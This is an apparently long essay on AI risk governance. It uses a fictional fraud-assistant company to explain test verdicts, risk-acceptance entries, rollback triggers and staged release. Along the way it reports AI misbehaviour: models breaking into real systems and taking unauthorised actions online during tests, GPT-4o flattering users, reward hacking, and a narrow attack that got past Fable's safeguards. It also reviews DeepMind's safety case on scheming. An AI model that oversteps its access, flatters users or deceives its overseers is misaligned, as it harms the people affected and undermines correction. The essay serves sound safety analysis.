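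Others read the same work as a clearer sign of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra of METR as saying that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders will struggle to choose between these readings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

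### Can a rare harm ever pass?

Testers would need about 3 million independent prompts without a failure to show, from those results alone, that a system fails less than 1 time in a million. A fair objection is that a rule with this consequence would never allow a pass verdict on the most serious harms.

The rule also allows evidence from sources other than prompts. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of safe ones, and calculates that one failed run gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate of harm is 1 in 1,000. A team that can build such an attack, and confirm those rates on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, may need only a few runs.

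Testers can also count a more common event that precedes the harm. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and so makes a category easier to test. Suppose a developer has good evidence that at most 1 in 1,000 partly harmful answers would be complete enough to use. If 2,995 independent trials show no partly harmful answers, the rate of partly harmful answers is below 1 in 1,000, so the rate of usable ones is below 1 in a million. The second figure depends on the estimate of how many partly harmful answers are usable, so the developer has to defend the evidence for that estimate as carefully as the test.

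Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of behaviour can never establish an upper limit on capability, because no method shows whether evaluators have drawn out the best a model can do. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators only have to draw out more than attackers can. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, or permission to retrain it, but they lose this advantage if someone steals the weights. The exception doesn't cover a misaligned model acting by itself, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

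I find this persuasive for misalignment and less so for misuse. The October review fits the pattern because METR's confidence came mostly from the limits of the July models, and that argument weakens as models become more capable. Some claims about rare harms will therefore keep the verdict "insufficient evidence" for now, since a more lenient rule would change the verdict without adding evidence.

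### Delay and quiet release

A nervous tester can abuse the "insufficient evidence" verdict by repeatedly asking for one more run, while a product team can abuse it by quietly releasing the assistant and telling customers that testers found no failures, which is true of the first run but misleading.

Both are easier when the verdict has no consequences. The plan should therefore state what the company will do while the evidence is missing, what result would settle the question, the deadline for getting it, and who decides if the deadline passes. The wait can be short, as when OpenAI took 25 days to settle whether Astra had critical cyber capabilities. A company can sometimes release the product in the meantime with stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

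If the company compared a wrong release with a needless delay when it set its standard of evidence, it has already estimated the losses from delay. Managers can stop testing if another month of it would lose more than it could plausibly save. They should record that they are accepting a risk and leave the verdict unchanged.

A company can also release a model quietly to its own staff before customers see it. One of Calvin's complaints about Anthropic was that it had a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Internal use hardly matters for the fraud assistant, but if a model writes its developer's code or runs its developer's monitoring systems, the verdict should apply from the day staff start using it.

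Vague claims make quiet release even easier. Cotra thinks companies' current statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that the greater need is for concrete evidence from both the companies and outside investigators. An evaluator has little choice but to record insufficient evidence for such a claim, and should say that the wording is part of the reason.

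### More tests, a narrower release or other evidence

One way the fraud company can respond to its verdict is to release the assistant to fewer people. If it caps the number of accounts so that it expects 30,000 attack attempts a year instead of 100,000, the same 500 tolerated answers allow a failure rate of about 1.7 per cent, which is above the first run's upper bound of 1.2 per cent. The single-message attacker would still block a pass. The company would also have to write this down as a new claim with a cap it can enforce, because otherwise it would just be lowering its forecast after seeing the result.

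Specialists could gather another kind of evidence by attacking the assistant in a few long campaigns, after showing that the same campaigns succeed against a version known to help with fraud. Engineers could also remove a tool that fraudsters need, such as the ability to send email, so that a harmful answer does less damage. Removing the tool would change the target, and perhaps the harm that the managers have to tolerate, but it wouldn't show that the assistant refuses more often.

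The company decides to run more tests. It narrows the claim to English text, switches off voice and the other languages, and registers a second run of 845 unrelated prompts, so it doesn't have to guess how closely related the prompts are. The prompts come from reported scams, no two use the same trick, and they include attacks through the assistant's tools. People who have investigated fraud carry out the attacks from ordinary accounts and reply to refusals as often as the claim's budget allows. Each conversation counts as one trial.

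The judge flags nothing, the digest is the same before and after the run, and the testers find no problem in the other checks. If the judge catches 71 per cent of harmful answers, the low end of its measured range, the upper bound on the failure rate is just under 0.5 per cent.

Because that bound combines two uncertain measurements, its guaranteed confidence is 92.5 per cent. The company's plan applies the 95 per cent standard to the run itself and uses 71 per cent as the judge's sensitivity. An assistant exactly at the limit then has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean run, or about 3.4 per cent if the judge's true sensitivity is the measured 80 per cent. A stricter company that required 95 per cent confidence in both measurements together would need about 1,040 prompts.

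The company did not order the second run to replace a bad result, which would have made the run suspect. The first run also had no failures, but it could not have led to a pass, and the report includes both runs. The company records a pass for English text. The verdict for voice and the other languages remains insufficient evidence.

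## Accepting residual risk

The fraud company has a pass for English text. The verdict for voice and the other languages is insufficient evidence, and the company has switched them off, but the product team wants to open them to a few customers before anyone has tested them. The testers can't decide this, because their verdict covers only what the results support. Someone with authority has to decide whether the company will accept the remaining risk, and sign that decision. This is called risk acceptance.

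A passing verdict also needs a risk acceptance. English text passed, but it may still produce up to 500 harmful answers a year, which the managers accepted when they chose the threshold.

Companies have good reason to record the verdict and the acceptance of risk in separate entries. Testers know how strong the evidence is but seldom have the authority to expose other people to harm, while a manager may have that authority but also gains from the release. If one entry held both judgements, the manager could press the testers to change "insufficient evidence" to "pass", and readers would mistake a business decision for a test result. After an accident, separate entries also let investigators see whether the manager relied on a misleading test result or knowingly accepted the risk.

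Anthropic separates the two decisions less, since its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

### Higher risk, higher authority

Older safety practice sets in advance who may accept a risk. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, grades a hazard by the severity and likelihood of the harm. A hazard that could kill someone is a high risk if it will probably occur during the equipment's life, and a serious risk if it is unlikely but possible. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept medium and low risks, a more senior programme executive accepts serious ones, and only the service's head of acquisition accepts high ones. A representative of the equipment's users must also agree to accept any serious or high risk.

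ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, lets the manufacturer decide who can accept each level of risk but requires top management to set the policy on acceptable risk. The manufacturer must also plan how to judge a risk whose probability it can't estimate, which usually means judging it by severity alone. If a risk is still too high and no further protection is practicable, the manufacturer may accept it only if it shows that the medical benefits outweigh the risk. It must then tell users about any significant risk that remains.

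The fraud company borrows from both standards. Its product manager may accept up to 50 harmful answers a year beyond the 500 already tolerated, its chief operating officer may accept up to 250, and only the board may accept more. If nobody has measured the failure rate, the company assumes every attack succeeds.

### Filling in an acceptance entry

The product team proposes a 90-day pilot of 20,000 conversations in voice and in languages other than English, and expects 1 in 100 of them, or 200, to be an attempt at fraud. The assistant will give at most about 1 harmful answer if it stays within the failure limit for English text, and 200 if it fails every time. The product manager could approve the pilot if the risk were 1 harmful answer, but not 200. There is no evidence that the lower figure is more likely, so the request goes to the chief operating officer, Ruth Dyer.

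The company's fraud investigator objects to the forecast. He argues that fraudsters look for new features, so 1 conversation in 50 is more realistic. The worst case would then be 400 harmful answers, more than Dyer has the authority to accept. She cuts the pilot to 12,000 conversations, so that the worst case is 240 even on his forecast.

| Field | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The assistant may help a customer commit fraud by voice or in a language other than English |
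| Evidence and its gaps | Insufficient evidence; no trials in these areas, and the pass for English text gives no failure rate for them |
| Size of harm | 120 harmful answers on the team's forecast if every attempt succeeds, 240 on the investigator's; a spoken script may do more damage, because a fraudster can play it to a victim |
| Alternatives considered | Wait for tests; open one language at a time; offer voice in English only. Dyer chose the pilot because some customers can't use text and the testers need real speech to design attacks |
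| Compensating measures | Invited accounts at least a year old, with checked identities; a hard cap of 12,000 conversations; no email tool; people fluent in each language read a random tenth of conversations |
| Owner | Ruth Dyer, chief operating officer |
| Dissent | The fraud investigator would wait for tests, and still thinks that invited accounts will attract thieves who take them over |
| Expiry date | 2 May 2027, 90 days after signature, or sooner if a rollback condition occurs |

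The entry shows that the pilot could raise the year's total of harmful answers from 500 to 740. A reader who saw only the word "pilot" might have assumed the extra risk was negligible.

The report should estimate what each compensating measure achieves. Reading a random tenth of the conversations, or 1,200, takes about 40 hours at two minutes each. If the assistant gives 29 harmful answers across all the conversations, the readers have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If it gives only 5, the chance is 41 per cent. The readers are therefore likely to notice a badly broken safeguard but could easily miss an occasional failure.

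The software will switch the features off on 2 May unless someone signs a new entry. Dyer should refuse to renew the exception on the same evidence, since the company will have had three months to test voice. Otherwise, repeated renewals will make a temporary exception permanent.

### When an open objection rules out acceptance

In safety engineering, a defeater is an objection that could overturn a conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines what a developer may do about defeaters it has not answered. It reviews Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

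DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it matched the best humans at acting unnoticed and also understood its own situation. The company then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

The reviewers answered the first part with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, one change slipped past ordinary checks into a system with great reach, and a misaligned model with similar access might need only one such change to cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which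 is $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths. The reviewers set that threshold themselves because DeepMind's paper had not defined the term.

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the two abilities in real use.

DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters that it called important, but it expected its argument to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risk, and objected that it had neither estimated that risk nor explained why it was acceptable. They think a developer has to assess each remaining doubt, communicate it and get someone to accept it. Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can accept the risk while a defeater remains unmitigated.

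These criticisms apply to the published argument and don't show that Gemini was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it as research. They also regard the gaps as typical of the field.

Whether their rule forbids a release with an untested area depends largely on the claim that the acceptance relies on. Because nobody has tested voice, Dyer could not accept the risk on the claim that the assistant is safe there. Her entry instead claims that the pilot will produce fewer than 250 harmful answers even if the assistant fails every time. The untested failure rate doesn't undermine that claim, but a wrong forecast of attacks would. Halving the number of attacks that each conversation limit could contain would have covered a forecast that was wrong by a factor of two, and the smaller cap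 does nearly the same. The claim could still fail if fraudsters account for more than about 1 in 48 conversations, so the company has to count attempts during the pilot.

The reviewers also asked how long DeepMind's argument would remain valid. It depended on the model lacking certain abilities, including an understanding of its own situation, which developers are working to create because it makes the model a more useful product. The reviewers want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid, and the same reasoning supports setting an expiry date whenever a risk is accepted.

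### What developers count as acceptable

The main frameworks for advanced AI all let the developer judge its own risk, but they ask it different questions.

| Framework | What makes a risk acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The risk meets criteria that the developer has set, with a safety margin | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The benefits justify the risk left after safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in some cases |
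| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A safety case is adequate for each critical capability level that the model has reached | An internal governance body |

Under the EU code, a developer normally defines tiers of model capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, both individually and together. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds that developers will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

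METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sketches such tiers for an imaginary developer. A model reaches the tier for cyber attacks when it has a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking skills and monitor for misuse. METR warns that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient.

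The safety margin determines how close to eight hours the developer may go. METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 differed by a factor of about two, depending on whether METR counted successes through reward hacking. A developer relying on a similar test could allow for an error of that size by applying the safeguards once the estimate reaches four hours. But developers set their own margins and could choose five or seven hours with equal confidence.

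Anthropic weighs the remaining risk of a release against its benefits, and its policy sets no threshold that automatically forbids one. This lets the company consider evidence that test scores don't capture, but it also makes the decision harder to predict or challenge. METR's draft has a firmer rule for models that can do a full day's machine-learning work. A governance board and a third-party organisation must both approve a safety case before the developer may use such a model internally.

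### Why Anthropic's rating rose to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as very low. In April, it kept that rating for Claude Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. It raised the rating to low in its risk report of 14 August.

The immediate cause was a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times, after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all these cases the models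 were running without their cyber safeguards.

Anthropic raised the rating because it was uncertain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower one. It had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review the draft report against internal records. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) says the model's review described senior staff arguing both for and against the change.

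The incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic would notice misbehaviour, so The Next Web draws too sharp a distinction when it describes the increase as a response to uncertainty, not to new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company found the break-ins only through a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. He agrees with the rating of low because he thinks the whole argument could be mistaken. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents.

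The new rating had little visible effect on Anthropic's actions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company would not release its strongest internal model but was not broadly slowing development. Anthropic's policy does not name a rating at which it would have to stop, so an outsider can't tell how much closer the move from "very low" to "low" brings it to that point.

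The same report corrected February's rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because of the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people, mostly vetted by outside vendors, had exchanged some 133 million messages with models on platforms where the filters did not run. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, had staff read 92 of them, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February its executives had approved a risk report that did not consider these platforms. The discovery also led the company to think that other unknown gaps were more likely.

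An acceptance entry should therefore name someone to check that each compensating measure works. At the fraud company, an engineer could send a known fraud request by voice each morning and confirm that the filter blocks it and the log records it.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, but since May it has covered models that can replace the rare experts such a project would need. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to follow the threat more closely, and Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is reasonable as a main scenario. He worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon, and that companies will rewrite any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses.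 If a threshold changes between reports, the acceptance entry should give the result under both versions.

### Absolute risk or added risk

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current policy drops that promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, a developer should also consider how much risk its model adds when rivals' models already exist.

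But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies offer equally weak assistants, and fraudsters get a total of 500 harmful answers a year from them. If any one company withdraws, its fraudsters move to the other four, so the total stays at 500 and the victims are no better off. Each company can therefore truthfully put its own added risk at zero.

Anthropic's policy partly protects against this. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when it adds little to that risk itself. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must also analyse its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to bring about regulation. This protection depends largely on the absolute rating, because a company that rates the risk as low has little need for such a comparison.

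Under the policy, Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good. Neither situation applies when the race is close and some competitors are careless. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either one applies.

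OpenAI's April 2025 framework also allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Comparison makes sense when a model gives attackers nothing new. METR's draft requires strong protection against the theft of a model's weights, but exempts a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain very little. The fraud company could use this reasoning for its pilot only if it knew that fraudsters could get equally good help by voice elsewhere, at a similar cost. Even then, Dyer should leave the figure 240 in the entry and give the comparison separately as a reason for accepting the risk.

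### Who may accept risk for other people

A soldier's representative can object to a dangerous vehicle before the army buys it. Most of the people who would lose money to a scam written by the fraud assistant are not its customers, and nobody in Dyer's office represents them. Advanced models could harm almost everyone, and most of those people likewise have no representative when the risk is accepted.

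Some developers are uneasy about making these judgments themselves. Google DeepMind has written that society, not the company, should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues reply that society has not agreed on this, so a company that claims to prevent severe harm must at least state what scale of harm it means. Anthropic believes that its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate.

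For now, the case for leaving the decision with developers is mainly practical. They know their systems best, and outside review is slow. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review of a single published argument, and Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations for reviewing reports like its own. Its policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review, though it had not done so when the August report appeared. METR has since reviewed parts of that report.

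But the public hasn't consented to a risk just because the developer knows about it, and people can't object to a risk they have never heard of. Rep. Casar's office pressed Anthropic on what it had disclosed to government bodies, affected parties and the public. A company that accepts a risk owes others at least disclosure, though disclosure doesn't give them the power to block the decision.

A small company can address this without waiting for a regulator. Before signing, Dyer could have shown the entry to a bank's fraud team or a consumer group, who deal with victims every week and gain nothing from the release. They might well have told her that a spoken scam in a victim's own language is the hardest kind for them to stop. She would still have made the decision, but their objection would have appeared in the dissent field under their own name.

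## Setting rollback conditions

Customers are now using the fraud company's assistant in English text, and some will soon join the pilot in voice and other languages. Both releases rely on forecasts that could be wrong, so the company also has to decide in advance what would make it reverse them. Without these rollback conditions, the decision is left to the people who have just launched the product, and they will usually find a reason to delay.

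### The parts of a condition

A promise to "monitor the assistant closely" doesn't oblige anyone to act. A usable condition has seven parts, shown here for English text.

| Part | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | Harmful answers to attempts at fraud |
| Measurement | People read every recorded attempt, about 2,000 a week |
| Trigger level | 19 or more harmful answers in a week |
| Time limit | Stricter filter within four hours; decision on withdrawal within two days |
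| Person with authority | The fraud investigator, or the duty engineer in his absence |
| Fallback version | The same assistant with a stricter filter and no email tool |
| Test for restoring service | The attacks responsible fail in fresh attempts, any changed version passes its retest, and Ruth Dyer signs |

At two minutes each, reading 2,000 attempts takes about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs.

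The investigator can restrict the assistant without asking the product team. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a similar separation. One way to comply is to assign risk monitoring to an executive who has no responsibility for research or product.

A time limit is realistic only if the company has practised meeting it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary US guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It recommends that they run drills, agree severity scores beforehand, have a quick way to shut agents down, and verify their containment before letting agents resume.

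The restoration test has to require more than a lower count the following week. After a false alarm, the next count will probably be close to normal whatever the company does, so even a useless repair will seem to have worked.

### Choosing a response

Full withdrawal makes sense when harmful answers keep coming and nobody knows how to stop them, but it also takes the assistant away from honest customers. If the harm is limited to one tool or language, the company can switch off just that tool or language. Tighter safeguards keep every feature running but make the assistant refuse more legitimate requests. Retesting is the right response when the company has reason to doubt its evidence but has seen no increase in harm, and it can tighten the safeguards while it waits for the results.

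Someone has to work out these options before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to draw a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking the rest of the service, and the consequences of doing nothing. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organisations that can't see how far an incident extends may suspend far more than they need to.

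### How often a weekly trigger is wrong

At the 0.5 per cent limit, 2,000 attempts produce 10 harmful answers a week on average. If these occur independently, the chance of exactly k in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

e^(−10) × 10^k / k!

Adding this up for every k from 19 upwards gives 0.7 per cent, so an assistant exactly at the limit will set off a false alarm about 1 week in 139. The chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is 1 − 0.993^52, or about 31 per cent.

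If the failure rate doubles to an average of 20 harmful answers a week, the count reaches the trigger of 19 in 62 per cent of weeks, and the company has an 85 per cent chance of noticing within two weeks. A smaller rise takes much longer to notice. At an average of 15 a week, 50 per cent above the limit, the count reaches the trigger in only 18 per cent of weeks, and the average wait is more than five weeks.

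The trigger can also miss a change in an assistant that normally does well. If the count rises from its usual 2 a week to 10, the assistant is still within its limit, but something has probably changed. The company could add a warning level of 7 a week, at which it would retest the assistant. The count would reach that level in about 0.5 per cent of weeks if the average were still 2, and in 87 per cent of weeks if the average had risen to 10.

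### Combining the weeks

Raising the trigger reduces false alarms but misses more real ones. A sequential test improves the trade-off by combining evidence from successive weeks. *Validity and timeliness of syndromic influenza surveillance*, a study of the 2009 flu wave, used one called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The fraud company would keep a running total C, updated each week:

new C = the larger of 0 and (old C + this week's count − k).

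The allowance k lies between the acceptable average, 10, and the average the company wants to detect, 20:

k = (20 − 10) / (ln 20 − ln 10) = 14.43.

Counts below 14.43 lower the total, but never below zero. The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. Starting from zero, that takes 25 harmful answers in one week, or 39 over two weeks if neither week returns the total to zero.

The gambler example used earlier for repeated checks also explains the choice of 10. Each week a new gambler stakes 1/52 of a dollar against the claim that the assistant is within its limit. The week's count multiplies each running stake by 2^(count − 14.43), a factor that averages at most 1 if the claim is true. The gamblers stake $1 in total over the year, so the chance that their combined holdings ever reach $20 is then at most 5 per cent. A single gambler would have to multiply the stake by 1,040 to reach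 $20 alone, and a total of 10 corresponds to nearly that much (2^10, or 1,024). The chance of a false alarm during the year is therefore at most about 5 per cent. Summing the Poisson probabilities gives a figure nearer 1 per cent.

| Rule | False alarm within a year, at the limit | Doubled rate noticed in 1 week | In 2 weeks | In 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 in any week | 31% | 62% | 85% | 94% |
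| 23 in any week | 1.5% | 28% | 48% | 63% |
| Running total of 10 | About 1% | 16% | 59% | Over 80% |

The running total responds more slowly than a weekly trigger of 19 but gives far fewer false alarms. It also does better than a trigger of 23 from the second week onwards. The company can use both the running total and the trigger of 19. A count of 19 in a week would bring in the stricter filter, which is easy to reverse. A running total of 10 would lead to withdrawal unless the investigator finds an error in the count.

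The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much disruption each one causes. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka*, a study of animal health reports, set its CUSUM to give an expected one false alarm every 52 weeks. That rate would be reasonable if an alarm only prompted a closer look, but disruptive if it shut down a product.

Reading every attempt may also take too much work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge for most outputs and human labels for a small sample. The method estimates the failure rate from the judge's labels, then corrects it by the difference between the human and AI labels on the sample. It raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average failure rate since release exceeds the upper bound on the original rate by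 more than a chosen tolerance. This limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run without assuming that the judge is accurate.

However, an average taken since release can hide a recent rise in failures. Suppose the assistant fails 0.25 per cent of the time for 40 weeks, then 1 per cent. The overall average will take another 20 weeks to reach 0.5 per cent, and by then the assistant will have given about 400 more harmful answers. A company using this method should restart the average regularly.

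### When the counts come in bursts

The false-alarm figures hold only if harmful answers occur independently, but one popular trick can produce dozens in a few days. If such bursts double the variance of the weekly count while its average stays at 10, the chance of reaching 19 in a given week rises from 0.7 to 4.4 per cent under a negative binomial distribution, a common model for such counts. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises from 31 to 90 per cent.

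*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows that a sequential guarantee can fail badly in practice. Han and Qu used a monitor to decide when forecasting models should adapt to new data. On artificial data that met the guarantee's assumptions, the monitor gave a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On uncorrupted real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee allowed about 7. On one weather dataset, the automatic response to these alarms repeatedly made the forecasts break down completely at a point where the unmonitored system had recovered.

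These figures come from a forecasting system, so they don't apply to a chatbot. But the fraud company can run its rule on old logs before relying on it, and choose a first response that does little harm if the alarm is false.

Changes in recording can also look like changes in safety. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, a history of US vaccine monitoring, describes recorded seizure rates that rose over time, most likely because data collection had improved. If the fraud company hires reviewers who are better at spotting harmful answers, its count of them may rise for the same reason. Old counts can also change, though *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume they don't. A victim's complaint in March may reveal a harmful answer from January, so the company should keep each week's original count beside the revised one.

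The number of harmful answers also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts double to 4,000 a week, an assistant at the limit gives 20 harmful answers a week even though its failure rate hasn't changed. The company should adjust the expected count for the number of attempts when it judges the failure rate. It should also track the yearly total, because its managers agreed to tolerate 500 harmful answers a year regardless of the number of attempts.

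### Triggers that are not counts

Some events should trigger a response even if the weekly count looks normal.

| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new attack works across many requests | Block it, or withdraw the assistant if blocking fails | Few people may know it yet |
| The running target no longer matches its digest | Return to the tested version | The verdict covers a different system |
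| A risk acceptance expires | Switch off the feature | Nobody now accepts the risk |
| Testers find a fault in the test | Tighten safeguards and retest | The pass may have been unjustified |
| Filters or logs stop working | Restrict the assistant until they work | A low count may only mean that nobody is counting |

The company could define the first event by adapting its rule for repeatable attacks, counting any attack that works on 8 of 10 fresh requests for different kinds of fraud. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes judging the severity of such an attack by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By those criteria, the company would need to respond faster to a single prompt circulating on a public forum than to an attack that needs an expert and fifty retries.

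A fault in the test can invalidate a pass even if the assistant has not changed. The company passed the assistant on English text after 845 trials in which the judge found no harmful answers, assuming that the judge catches at least 71 per cent of them. If a later check shows that it catches only half, the same results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.71 per cent, which is over the limit.

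### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a few customers and adds more if the results stay acceptable. The EU code lists staged release as an example safeguard, for instance by limiting access to vetted users at first and expanding access as monitoring results come in. The fraud company could have opened English text in three stages, assuming attempts rise in proportion to the number of customers.

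| Customers | Attempts a week | Weekly trigger | Chance of noticing a doubled rate | Chance of noticing a tenfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 4 | 2% | 73% |
| 25% | 500 | 8 | 13% | Over 99% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 19 | 62% | Over 99% |

The percentages are for a single week, and each trigger gives a false alarm in less than 1 per cent of weeks when the rate of harmful answers is exactly at the limit. The first stage can reveal a gross failure while it causes only about 5 harmful answers a week, compared with 100 at full release. The first stage can't show that the assistant meets a limit of 1 in 200, so a first month without alarms can't replace the trials.

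The early customers may also include few fraudsters, for example if the company invites only long-standing customers with checked identities. The company should therefore expand after a set number of fraud attempts rather than a set number of weeks.

### Two withdrawals

OpenAI released the over-agreeable GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also encouraged people's anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

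Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The small trial, which was a kind of staged release, missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery can make people like them more. OpenAI later promised to let such behaviour block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a score.

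A government order led to the second withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, but the company said at launch that narrower attacks would probably work. The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers of one such attack, which led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit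 one of them. Anthropic found that weaker public models could do the same. If that is right, the attack was within what the evaluation had predicted.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The order came amid official concern about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

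Neither company's account mentions a rollback condition set in advance. OpenAI decided over a weekend that the model wasn't meeting its expectations. Anthropic obeyed an order, and it says the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. Both could act quickly because they ran the models on servers they controlled and had older models to fall back on.

### What a company cannot take back

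Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and remove its safeguards. NIST has assessed several open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. An evaluator can warn users about a bad result, but can't recall the copies they have already downloaded.

Information is equally hard to recover. If the fraud assistant writes a convincing investment scam and is switched off the next day, the fraudster still has the script.

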